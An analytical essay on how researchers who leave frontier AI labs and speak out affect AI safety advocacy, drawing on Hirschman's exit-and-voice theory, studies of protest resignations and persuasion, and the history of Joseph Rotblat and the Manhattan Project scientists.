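# How departing insiders affect the credibility and direction of AI safety advocacy

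## Exit, voice and the choice facing a worried employee

A departing insider is someone who leaves an organisation and then speaks publicly about its conduct or its risks. Physicists, engineers and company scientists have done this over nuclear weapons, nuclear power and tobacco, and some AI researchers have done it in the 2020s. Several of them have gone into AI safety advocacy, the public effort to reduce the risks of advanced AI through law, company policy or slower development. Most of them came from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People disagree about whether leaving helps. A leaver may give legislators information they could not get elsewhere. She may also turn a technical question into a quarrel between camps, or lose the attention of her former colleagues, the one audience that could have changed the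 product directly.

A researcher at an AI company who comes to think its work is creating a serious danger can stay quiet and carry on, object to her manager or the board, leave without giving a reason, or leave and say why in public. She might also become a whistleblower, a current or former insider who discloses specific wrongdoing or danger, often with legal protection. She would not have to resign to do so.

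Discussions of this choice usually start with *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book by the economist Albert Hirschman. It is mostly about customers, party members and citizens, but its reasoning applies to employees with few changes.

### How exit and voice work

Hirschman assumed that every organisation sometimes goes wrong, and asked what makes its managers notice and correct the problem. One mechanism is exit, in which customers buy elsewhere, members let their subscriptions lapse or employees resign, and managers see the loss in their accounts or staff lists. The other is voice, which is any attempt to change the organisation by complaint, argument or protest, from inside or outside.

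Exit is hard to ignore but carries little information. When a researcher leaves, a manager can put it down to pay, exhaustion, a better offer or conscience. Voice lets an employee say exactly what is wrong, but it takes time and nerve, and it works only if somebody with power listens. Managers also need some people to leave, as a warning, but not so many at once that there is no time to recover. Hirschman's best case was a mixture of alert customers, whose early exit warns the firm, and inert ones, who stay and keep it alive while it fixes its problems.

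Being able to leave easily makes an employee less likely to use voice, or argue for change from inside, but it gives managers more reason to listen when she does, because she might go. Loyalty is an attachment that delays exit. A loyal employee stays past the point where others would have left, tries harder to fix things, and can threaten to leave unless something changes without seeming to bluff. The threat works only if managers believe it and would mind losing her.

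*Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) describes two cases in which American officials changed a president's course by threatening to resign. In March 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department threatened to resign if President Bush renewed a warrantless surveillance programme that the department had concluded was illegal, and Bush changed the programme. In the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, the department's political appointees threatened to resign together if he replaced the acting attorney general to help overturn the election, and Trump backed down. Nobody in either group had to leave. They were senior, they acted together, and the president would have had trouble running the department without them. A single researcher three levels below a company's chief executive has none of these advantages.

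Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave. He noticed that the Nigerian railways ran badly despite stiff competition from trucks, the reverse of what an economist would expect. He reasoned that the shippers who cared most about good service, and who would have made the most trouble, had already moved to the roads. The railway lost its best critics, and because the state covered its deficits, the lost revenue put little pressure on it to improve. Schools can decline in the same way when the most demanding parents move their children to private ones. The people running such an organisation may even be glad to see its critics go.

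Something similar may have happened to the Presidential Advisory Council on HIV/AIDS. Six of its twenty members resigned in protest in June 2017, and Clark notes that Trump dismissed the rest six months later. The resignations may not have caused the dismissals, but they clearly did not give the remaining members more influence.

### Harm that a leaver cannot leave behind

A customer who dislikes one brand of soap can buy another and forget about the first. Hirschman saw that such a full exit is impossible when an organisation produces something nobody can escape. Parents who take their children out of a bad public school still live among its graduates. An official who resigns over a war remains a citizen of the country fighting it. People who leave in these cases stop helping to produce the harm but still have to live with it.

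A researcher who believes that her employer's AI systems could cause a catastrophe knows that it would affect her wherever she worked. She therefore still has an interest in voice after she leaves. She may also rationally stay in an organisation she has come to dislike if she thinks it would get worse without her.

A little algebra makes the structure plain (the notation is not Hirschman's). Let *H* be the harm she fears. Let *p* be the amount by which she can lower its probability by staying and arguing, *q* the amount by which she can lower it by leaving and speaking, and *C* the extra personal cost of leaving. Then she should leave and speak if

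(*q* − *p*) × *H* > *C*.

For the soap customer, leaving removes *H* altogether, so there is no need to compare *p* with *q*. The researcher's decision depends almost entirely on that comparison. Leaving in silence does little for her unless she values not taking part or her labour is hard to replace, in which case withdrawing it may slow the work. When *H* is very large, even a tiny difference between *p* and *q* settles the decision, but nobody can measure either of them, and a person with a good job has a strong incentive to overestimate *p*.

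### The officials who stayed

Hirschman's main illustration of that temptation was the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War. He drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), an article by James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. Thomson wrote that many of the war's doubters had been present at policy discussions while the war grew.

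Thomson called the process the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to become the house devil's advocate and invited him to state his objections at each new escalation. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for the right side, while the others felt they had given the case against the war a full hearing. The escalation then went ahead. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Thomson admitted that he enjoyed it when his own superior called him his "favorite dove".

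The "effectiveness" trap, as Thomson called it, kept such men from resigning. An official's chief asset is his reputation for being effective, and he protects it by choosing his fights, which generally means giving way on one issue to have influence on the next. If he leaves, he gives up even the marginal chance of preventing a few bad things. Meanwhile, the administration used its doubters to soothe critics of the war. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, also a doubter, spent three quarters of his working days on Vietnam public relations. Thomson himself worked on a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

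Hirschman added that a dissenter with an official role becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his view before he speaks. By agreeing to remain on the team, he also gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign.

Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner, and we can't tell from the record whether they would have. Thomson was also a departing insider with his own choices to justify, which may have shaped this account. Hirschman allowed, with some irony, that when a great power is on a dangerous course, the world may need a few enlightened officials too spineless to resign, so that somebody sensible is still inside when the worst crisis comes.

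In a harsher version of the trap, the person who stays makes the objectionable thing work better. Clark describes Erica Newland, a junior lawyer in the Justice Department under Trump, who stayed to limit the damage by narrowing his executive orders. She later came to think that the narrowing had mainly made the orders easier for courts to accept. A safety researcher at a lab can face the same doubt if her tests and fixes help release a system that she thinks nobody should build.

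### What became of those who resigned in protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck studied twentieth-century resignations from high office in the United States and Britain. They classed a resigner as a protester if he made public, clear and attributable criticism between six months before his departure and two years after it. Shapiro (1976) gives their main figures in *Book Review*.

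| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Of the American officials who resigned in public protest, 11.8% returned to government at any rank, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck concluded that Americans rarely protested because the system punished them for it. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017) draws the same lesson from their book, that anyone who hopes to work at a high level in Washington again had better not resign in protest.

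These percentages seem to come from small samples. One person out of 34 would give 3% and four out of 34 would give 11.8%, so the American result may rest on a few dozen careers. The British figures fit 19 of 42 protesters and 15 of 36 quiet resigners, in which case the apparent advantage of protest there is noise. The contrast between the countries remains, and in Britain protest seems to have done little or no harm to a minister's career.

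Weisband and Franck explained the contrast by what officials still have after they resign. A British minister keeps a seat in Parliament, with a platform and a future in the party, while an American cabinet secretary has neither. Thomson had made the same observation about Vietnam, noting that officials had no backbench to retreat to. Weisband and Franck proposed a constitutional amendment that would fill the cabinet from Congress.

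Shapiro was not persuaded by most of this. A protester might fail to return because of the protest, because the other party had won the next election, or because he was sick of government, and the statistics don't show which reason applied. All resigners matter more in a parliamentary system, where the opposition has few other ways to learn what the government is doing, so he thought the comparison nearly meaningless. He also doubted that protesters are more principled. Some want vindication or higher office, and a person who has staked his reputation on a public break has a motive to present the facts selectively. I think his criticism of the statistics is right, but it doesn't refute the simpler point that a leaver with an independent base risks less by speaking.

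Protest resignations were long rare. According to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017), apart from the Watergate resignations there was no wave between the invasion of Cambodia in 1970 and the early 1990s, when a handful of young diplomats left over Bosnia. The numbers then rose. Clark found more than a hundred in Trump's first term, and CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, an analysis by an advocacy group, counted 72 in the early months of his second. These totals are not directly comparable with the 1975 figures. Clark included any resignation accompanied by a sign of disagreement, and 87 of her resigners held part-time posts, mostly on advisory boards, where leaving cost them little or no salary. That pattern is consistent with the idea that people protest more when they have less to lose.

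### Later amendments to the theory

Thirty years after the book appeared, Dowding, John and colleagues, in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed the research it had inspired and found the results somewhat disappointing. They thought the scheme looked simpler than it was, because "exit" and "voice" each cover several different acts. Dowding and John, in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, later separated three kinds of each for users of public services. The exits were moving house, switching to a private provider and switching to another public one. The forms of voice were private complaint, voting and collective action. Similar distinctions matter a good deal for employees, because leaving for a competitor, a university or a campaign group can each affect the old employer very differently.

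Formal models have made the link between leaving and bargaining power more precise. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, exit causes losses that an organisation's leaders can prevent by choosing a different policy. Voice is the capacity to take part in setting that policy, and it gives members a share of the total gain from avoiding exit. If the leaders would lose nothing when a member leaves, there is no gain to share, and her voice is worth nothing to her. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, William Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) similarly find that complaint works when a citizen can credibly leave and the government depends on her staying.

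Cameron and de Figueiredo's *Quitting in Protest*, which models the civil service, complicates Hirschman's claim that those who care most leave first. In the model, when a president imposes policy from the centre, some officials quit rather than implicate themselves in it, but most of those who leave are moderates. Officials with more extreme views may stay and wait for a president they like. After a few changes of government, the agency contains extremists and people who do little work. This result depends on regular changes of leadership, which companies do not have, so a lab's most worried researchers have less reason to wait. Still, the model is a reason not to assume that those who stay are indifferent.

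### What differs at a frontier lab

Only a handful of organisations can afford the computing power to train a frontier model, so a researcher who leaves the labs altogether usually leaves that kind of research as well. She also has no institutional position from which to argue her case, unless a university, a charity or a government body takes her on.

A large part of her pay comes as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which she earns in instalments over several years. The part she has already earned is her vested equity, and she normally forfeits the rest if she resigns. While a company remains private, even vested shares can be hard to turn into money, because holders often need the company's permission to sell. Equity therefore raises the price of leaving. It also gives her a stake in the company's success after she has gone, so that a warning which damages the company damages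 her own savings. (Giving up that kind of money is one reason listeners might believe her.)

Rival labs are eager to hire, so a worried researcher's threat to leave is credible and painful for her employer. When a whole staff makes the threat together, the effect can be very large, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. But the exit that hurts a lab most is a move to a competitor, and a researcher who fears the technology itself gains little by building it somewhere else. Competition also lets managers answer her objections by saying that if they slow down, a less careful company will take the lead. This is the effectiveness trap applied to a whole firm instead of one official.

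Secrecy also makes an AI lab different from Hirschman's railway, whose customers could see for themselves that the trains were late. People outside a lab cannot inspect an unreleased model or read an internal safety test, so they often depend on insiders to learn that anything is wrong. An employee who leaves takes her knowledge with her, but it goes out of date within months, and her duty of confidentiality may stop her from producing the evidence. Her credibility then depends heavily on corroboration from documents or from people who did not get the claim from her.

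### Three outcomes to look for

One way to judge a departure is by whether it strengthened outside oversight, meaning checks on an organisation by people it does not control, such as regulators, courts, legislators and independent evaluators. A gain might be a new law, an investigation, a document that investigators would not otherwise have seen, or a new body able to test the company's claims. Press coverage alone does not count. The Watergate resignations of October 1973 are a strong case. Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy lost their posts after refusing President Nixon's order to dismiss the special prosecutor. Shapiro credits them with helping to force Nixon to surrender the White House tapes, bring about the appointment of a new prosecutor and start the impeachment inquiry.

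A departure may also split opinion, among the public or among the experts and campaigners who had shared the leaver's concern. Some disagreement is healthy, but it does damage when people take sides over whether they like the leaver and stop discussing the danger. Shapiro thought presidents often had little choice but to discredit an official who had defected, since they could not answer him without revealing secrets, and that personal attacks then crowded out the argument. A company with trade secrets is in much the same position.

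The last is whether the organisation still listened, both to the leaver and to the colleagues who shared her worries and stayed. This is easy to overlook because it happens out of sight. In 1973 Robert Bork, the Solicitor General, carried out Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor. Richardson and his deputy had urged Bork to stay in office to give the department some continuity. He kept the prosecution team running and appointed Leon Jaworski as the new special prosecutor.

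## When people believe someone who has left

A resignation can strengthen outside oversight, or keep a lab listening, only if somebody believes the person who resigned. Psychologists and political scientists have studied why people believe a speaker for decades, mostly by giving strangers a short text and changing the name or background of its supposed author. None of the experiments described here involved AI or people who had really quit a job, but they give a fairly good idea of what makes listeners suspicious. Leaving an organisation removes only some of those reasons for suspicion.

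### Arguing against one's own side

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator*, had people read an argument for giving the courts either more power or less, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts. When he argued for stronger courts, against his own interest, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

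*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tried to work out why this happens. Participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the overhaul. The experimenters varied whether his past tied him to industry or to environmental groups, and whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and tourist businesses.

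Readers had two separate suspicions about the speaker. If he had an environmental past, they thought he was sincere but suspected that his background had distorted what he knew, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was talking to environmentalists, they thought he was insincere and suspected him of saying what his audience wanted to hear, a reporting bias. Either suspicion made him less persuasive. When he took a position that readers would not have expected from his past or his audience, they were more inclined to attribute it to the facts about the river.

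The lawyer who once worked with industry and now argues for the river is the closest equivalent in these experiments to a departing insider. But a resignation counters the suspicion of reporting bias much better than it counters the other suspicion. Critics can't easily say that a researcher who has resigned is criticising her lab to please her manager, but they can still say that she arrived with her mind made up, or that all her friends believe the same thing. Reporting bias can also return if she takes a job with a campaign group, because her warnings are then what her new employer wants to hear.

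The effect is not entirely dependable. Wood listed about nine earlier studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally, but not always, did better. In one experiment, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. She also suspected that surprise would stop helping when a message was too far from what listeners already thought, because they would look for any explanation other than that it was true. If she was right, a former employee who says a lab skipped a safety test is easier to believe than one who says the lab may cause human extinction, even if both gave up the same career.

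### Corrections from the wrong party

Studies of political rumours have used larger samples. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, studied the false rumour that President Obama's 2010 health care law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010 he recruited 1,701 American adults online and gave most of them one of four versions of a news story, while a control group read nothing. The first version contained only the rumour. The second added a correction from medical and pensioners' associations. The other two included that correction and a denial from either a Democratic or a Republican politician. The Republican was the unexpected source, since his party opposed the law.

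| Share rejecting the rumour | No story | Rumour only | Neutral correction | Neutral and Democratic | Neutral and Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 50% | 45% | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Attentive readers | 57% | 46% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Readers interviewed twice, at once | 58% | 43% | 58% | 61% | 68% |
| The same readers, about a week later | 57% | 43% | 51% | 53% | 58% |

In the full sample, the source of the correction made almost no difference. Among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, the Republican's correction did nine points better than the others. This gap was only marginally significant against the neutral correction and not significant against the Democratic one. The Republican did best with voters of both parties, which suggests that Democrats were not simply following their own leaders.

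A week later his advantage over no story at all had shrunk to one point. Berinsky found similar fading in a second study of 1,000 people that autumn. Among those he interviewed twice, the Republican correction raised rejection of the rumour by 15 points at first and by 8 points a month later. He also asked some participants questions that made them reread the false quotations, which lowered rejection from 54% to 42% among people who had seen no correction. Familiarity made the claim more believable without any new evidence, and could presumably do the same for a leaver's allegation or a company's reassurances. A single dramatic interview may therefore have little effect unless a hearing, an investigation or a document follows it before people forget.

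Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, found a stronger effect. They recruited 970 people for a pilot and 1,338 for the main experiment through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. Some then read a correction from scientists, Democrats or Republicans, with nearly the same wording for every source in the main experiment. Republican politicians were the most persuasive. In The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), the two researchers reported that Republican and independent readers rated climate change up to 15 percent more serious when the correction came from a Republican instead of a scientist.

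Only about a fifth of the participants in the main experiment were Republicans, so each version reached fewer than about 70 of them. The result has also been hard to extend. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found much smaller effects from messages of this sort. An unexpected source seems to help sometimes, by a modest amount and for a short time.

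These results are also hard to apply to people who have left. The senator who denied the rumour was still a Republican, and his denial would have been much less surprising if he had changed parties first. A researcher who criticises her lab while working there is in the senator's position, but one who left two years ago to run an advocacy group is closer to a senator who had changed parties.

### What a sacrifice proves

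Benegal and Scruggs suggested that Republicans who accept climate science persuade people partly because taking that position can hurt them. Bob Inglis, a congressman from South Carolina, lost the Republican primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. Economists call such an act a costly signal, meaning that people believe it because someone who did not mean it would have little reason to accept the harm.

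A public warning is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker's loss falls within a certain range. Suppose that warning the public brings her a benefit *B*, in attention or new work, and a loss *K*, in pay and friendships. A cynic who does not believe the warning will give it only if *B* > *K*. A sincere person also puts some value *V* on having warned people, so she will speak if *B* + *V* > *K*. Speaking therefore distinguishes sincere people from cynics only when *K* lies between *B* and *B* + *V*. If the loss is smaller, cynics will speak too, and if it is larger, even sincere people will keep quiet. Because the net loss matters, a researcher who gives up shares but takes a better-paid job at a rival has proved very little. Listeners who cannot see her new contract, savings or other offers will find it hard to tell how much she really gave up.

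A sacrifice is also evidence only of sincerity, since people have given up far more than a salary for false beliefs. In the terms of the 1978 experiment, it is evidence against reporting bias but not against knowledge bias. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the equity he forfeited was a reason to think he meant what he said, but his short tenure limited how much he could have learned there.

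### How former colleagues hear it

The public and the lab may judge the same leaver differently. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002), Australians read positive or negative remarks about Australia from an Australian or foreign speaker. They tolerated criticism from a compatriot surprisingly well but became defensive when a foreigner made it. University students reacted in the same way to criticism of students. In a further experiment, motive explained the difference, as participants thought insiders' criticism was more legitimate and more constructive.

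Matthew Hornsey reported in the University of Queensland's *It's OK if we say it, no one else can* (2004) that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as foreigners who had never visited. This ought to worry former employees, who know the lab well but no longer belong to it.

Formal membership may not be enough to make a critic credible either. *Group-directed criticisms and recommendations for change* (Hornsey, Grice and colleagues, 2007) found that newcomers who criticised a group aroused more resistance than old-timers did, because people thought them less attached to it. *Responses to within-group criticism* (Tarrant and Campbell, 2007) found that people were most sensitive to remarks from members with a record of breaking the group's norms, even when the remarks were praise. Someone who resigns after twelve years of ordinary good work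 will therefore probably get a better hearing from her colleagues than someone who resigns after six months of arguing with them. Her colleagues may be wrong to treat the two differently, since the newcomer could have noticed something they had stopped seeing.

Going public adds a further penalty. In *Keeping it in-house*, Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005) found that people thought it less appropriate for a member to criticise the group in front of outsiders. In another experiment, insiders had their usual advantage over outsiders when they criticised in private, but lost it when the criticism went to a large public audience. So a leaver who goes public becomes useful to legislators and journalists, but is likely to lose some of the goodwill she had at the lab.

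Bystanders are kinder to an insider who criticises her own group. In *Rules of engagement*, Adelman and Verkuyten (2019) described a poster to 808 ethnic Dutch adults during the arguments over refugees in Europe. The poster blamed either the Dutch or refugees for the country's problems with receiving refugees, and the man who put it up had either a Dutch or a Middle Eastern name. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 3.48 when he seemed to be criticising his own group and 2.94 when he was criticising the other one. The difference is small, about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.36), but easy to detect in a sample of that size. Participants marked down even the Dutchman who blamed refugees, so they were not only protecting their own side. They apparently thought that people should criticise their own group and leave others alone.

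Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, criticized most of the classic studies for being too small and measuring only questionnaire answers. In their own larger, preregistered test, they confirmed the preference for insiders and found it was even stronger among uninvolved bystanders. In other experiments, they found that people would pay to punish a critic from outside the group. A person who has recently left a lab probably still counts as an insider to the general public, which cannot tell one AI researcher from another, but her former colleagues may already see her as an outsider.

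### From employee to campaigner

Many former insiders recommend laws or slower development, and some scientists fear that such advocacy ruins a researcher's credibility. In *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers and colleagues tested this on 1,235 American adults. Each read a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from a plain report of a finding to a demand for a particular policy, and only the call for more nuclear power stations hurt his credibility. Asking for limits on pollution from coal plants did not, so readers seem to have objected more to the nuclear policy than to advocacy itself. A former lab employee can probably call for action without much damage to her credibility, though proposing a specific and unpopular remedy may hurt it. However, the study did not test what happens when someone accuses a former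 employer or when the employer responds.

The sociologist David Bromley, who studied people leaving religious movements, thought that how people receive a leaver depends heavily on the public standing of the organisation she has left. *The social construction of contested exit roles* (1998) distinguishes three roles. A defector leaves an organisation that the public respects, such as an established church. Its officials largely control how she leaves, outsiders have little interest in taking her side, and the accepted story tends to be that she had some failing or simply changed. A whistleblower leaves, or testifies against, an organisation of middling standing, such as a business. The public accepts that it has a right to exist and that regulators should watch it, and she allies herself with a regulator over specific practices. An apostate leaves an organisation that many people already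 regard as dangerous, such as an unpopular sect. She joins a coalition of its opponents, who welcome an account of how bad the whole organisation is, and the organisation has little chance of persuading anyone otherwise.

By this account, two people could leave two organisations with equally accurate stories, and the public might dismiss one and celebrate the other. A careful listener should be more cautious when people readily accept an apostate's story, because her new allies can use the most lurid version of events and few people will check it.

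A frontier lab fits best in Bromley's middle group, with other businesses, but some people who leave one don't complain as whistleblowers do. A whistleblower might claim that the lab broke a promise to test a model, which a regulator with access to the records can settle. An apostate condemns the whole enterprise, for example by claiming that nobody should be building such systems at all, and no inspection of records will settle that. People who already distrust AI companies will tend to believe a former employee who makes this broader claim, while people who admire the companies will tend to treat her as a defector with personal reasons.

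### How much should one resignation count?

Experiments with strangers leave out much of this. The participants had nothing at stake, read one message in a few minutes, and had never worked with the speaker or received a reply from his employer's lawyers. The researchers assigned the speaker's history at random, but people who really leave choose to do so, and may differ from those who stay in judgement, temperament and what they have seen. In the political experiments the correction was known to be right, whereas a leaver's forecast about future AI systems may be impossible to check for years. Even a perfect persuasion experiment would show only how much people believe a speaker, and a legislator needs to know how much belief the speaker deserves.

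Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that an outsider sees a 20% chance that a lab with 3,000 staff is neglecting a grave danger. She expects one public resignation over safety in a given period if there is no such danger, because somebody in any large group will be alarmed or mistaken, and three if there is. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one resignation is 1 − *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number. This is 63% without the danger and 95% with it.

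To update, she multiplies her starting odds by the ratio of those two chances. Odds of 1 to 4 (0.25) times 95/63 (about 1.5) give 0.38, a probability of about 27%. The news that somebody has resigned raises her estimate by only seven points, because she should have expected a resignation nearly two times in three anyway.

The size of the lab matters a lot here. With 300 staff and the same rate of resignation per head, the expected numbers are 0.1 and 0.3, and a resignation would raise 20% to about 41%. It also matters whether she has merely heard of a resignation or knows the full count. If she knows that exactly one of the 3,000 resigned, her estimate should fall to about 9%, because a real danger would probably have driven out more. Exactly three resignations would raise it to about 48%. (This takes the expected numbers as given. If a contract or a large block of shares would keep people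 quiet even about a real danger, she should have expected fewer than three, and their silence would reassure her less.)

Now suppose that some of the staff joined the lab already convinced that all such work was reckless, and that on average two of them will resign in public whatever they find there. The expected numbers of resignations become three and five, the chances of at least one become 95% and 99%, and the 20% rises only to about 21%. Such a person may be right about the danger, but her resignation is weak evidence about this particular lab because she would have resigned from a careful one too. The resignation of a colleague who joined as an enthusiast and changed her mind because of what she saw is much better evidence. Any documents they bring out are equally good evidence whichever of them releases them.

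Corroboration can raise the probability that the danger is real far more than the resignation does. Suppose an internal test report turns up from someone who has never spoken to the person who left, and such a report is four times as likely to exist if the danger is real. The odds that the danger is real then rise from 0.38 to 1.5, and the probability from 27% to about 60%.

The factor of four depends on the second source being independent. If a second employee is only repeating what the leaver told him, he would probably say the same whether or not the danger was real, and the estimate stays at 27%. An outsider often can't tell whether he is independent. For example, an independent witness might have an 80% chance of coming forward if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not, while a friend repeating the story would have an 80% chance in either case. For an outsider who thinks the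 second employee is equally likely to be either, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.6, and the estimate rises to only about 38%. The same reasoning applies to people who leave together. The three engineers who resigned from General Electric in 1976 all belonged to one spiritual movement, so their agreement was weaker evidence than that of three strangers.

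## Joseph Rotblat and the atomic scientists

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who left the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, before anyone had tested one. He is usually remembered as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds, and half a century later he shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Almost nobody knew his reason when he left, and he didn't publish it for forty years, so his career is weaker evidence that worried scientists should walk out than the prize might suggest.

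### Leaving Los Alamos

Rotblat worked out in 1939 that a bomb might be possible. After Germany overran Poland, he proposed research on it to James Chadwick, his head of department at Liverpool. Rotblat hated the idea, but thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In early 1944 he followed Chadwick, by then head of the British team, to the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

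In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled two things that disturbed him at Los Alamos. In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was "to subdue the Soviets", who were then America's allies. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also warned him about a nuclear arms race after the war. Rotblat stayed because he thought German scientists might still find a shortcut to a bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that Chadwick told him in October 1944 of intelligence that Germany was not working on a bomb. Within days, Rotblat asked to leave the project.

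Chadwick warned Rotblat that this would cause trouble with the Americans. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, then produced a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe. He said he was helping her through a bad time and that Chadwick knew about it, but the visits broke a security rule. The agents had invented much of what they reported, but they had included dates and places, so Rotblat could prove them wrong.

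De Silva conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was partly true. His colleagues gave him a farewell party. A box of his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Security officers had therefore reduced Rotblat's resignation to what Hirschman would have called exit without voice. Some of his colleagues might have been ready to listen. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that many project scientists had begun to worry less about Germany and more about the world after the war. When Rotblat asked such scientists why they had stayed, the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others hoped the bomb would save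 American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the scientists who had these worries were a minority. An open resignation might have influenced a few of them, if any.

### A story with few witnesses

Rotblat disliked talking about the episode and wrote about it only when the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the project in 1945, asked him to. John Holdren, a *Bulletin* board member, agreed to do him a favour in return for the article. By then Groves and Chadwick were both dead, so neither could confirm or dispute the dinner conversation.

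Parts of the story have independent support. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. In a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Stan Norris found that Groves made two trips to Los Alamos in March 1944, so the dinner could have happened when Rotblat said it did. But Norris pointed out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months, which makes the news about Germany a likelier reason for leaving than the shock at dinner.

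Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat was partly pushed out. By Wellerstein's account of the argument, French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris, where their old boss was a known communist. This caused a row between London and Washington, and Chadwick could make things easier for himself by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. But the French dispute surfaced only in December. If Rotblat correctly remembered asking to leave in October, the dispute may have eased his departure but can't have prompted his request. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports further inconsistencies between his papers and his account. These problems don't cast doubt on his convictions, but they are a reason not to treat his departure as a pure test of conscience.

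### Objecting from inside

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory stayed and tried to prevent the bomb's use. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck, with Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch as leading members, sent a report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The Franck Report urged the government not to use the bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. Within days, four senior physicists on an official advisory panel, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, said they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

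In July, Szilard and about seventy colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

Szilard's loyalty came under suspicion too. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which Groves asked a British official to help examine Szilard's record and complained that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly over security. Groves's officers had treated Szilard, who stayed, much as they had treated Rotblat, who left. The Chicago scientists had put their case clearly to the right department, but secrecy kept them from taking it to Congress or the public, and the government had other experts who disagreed with them.

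### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak more freely, and they soon opposed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945. The bill, which the War Department supported, could have put serving officers in charge of atomic energy and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the project's laboratories went to Washington, explained nuclear physics to legislators and reporters, and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. They backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the army at the start of 1947.

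Many of the campaigners were returning to universities, so they had a platform and less to lose than in July 1945. They were also unusually united, and Congress had no other large group of people who understood the subject. Their campaign produced the clearest gain for outside oversight of any of the atomic scientists' efforts, and it didn't depend on anyone having resigned in protest.

It was only a partial victory. The Act kept strict secrecy, and Wellerstein describes how the commission's first leaders repeatedly tried and failed to loosen it. International control, the scientists' larger hope, failed at the United Nations.

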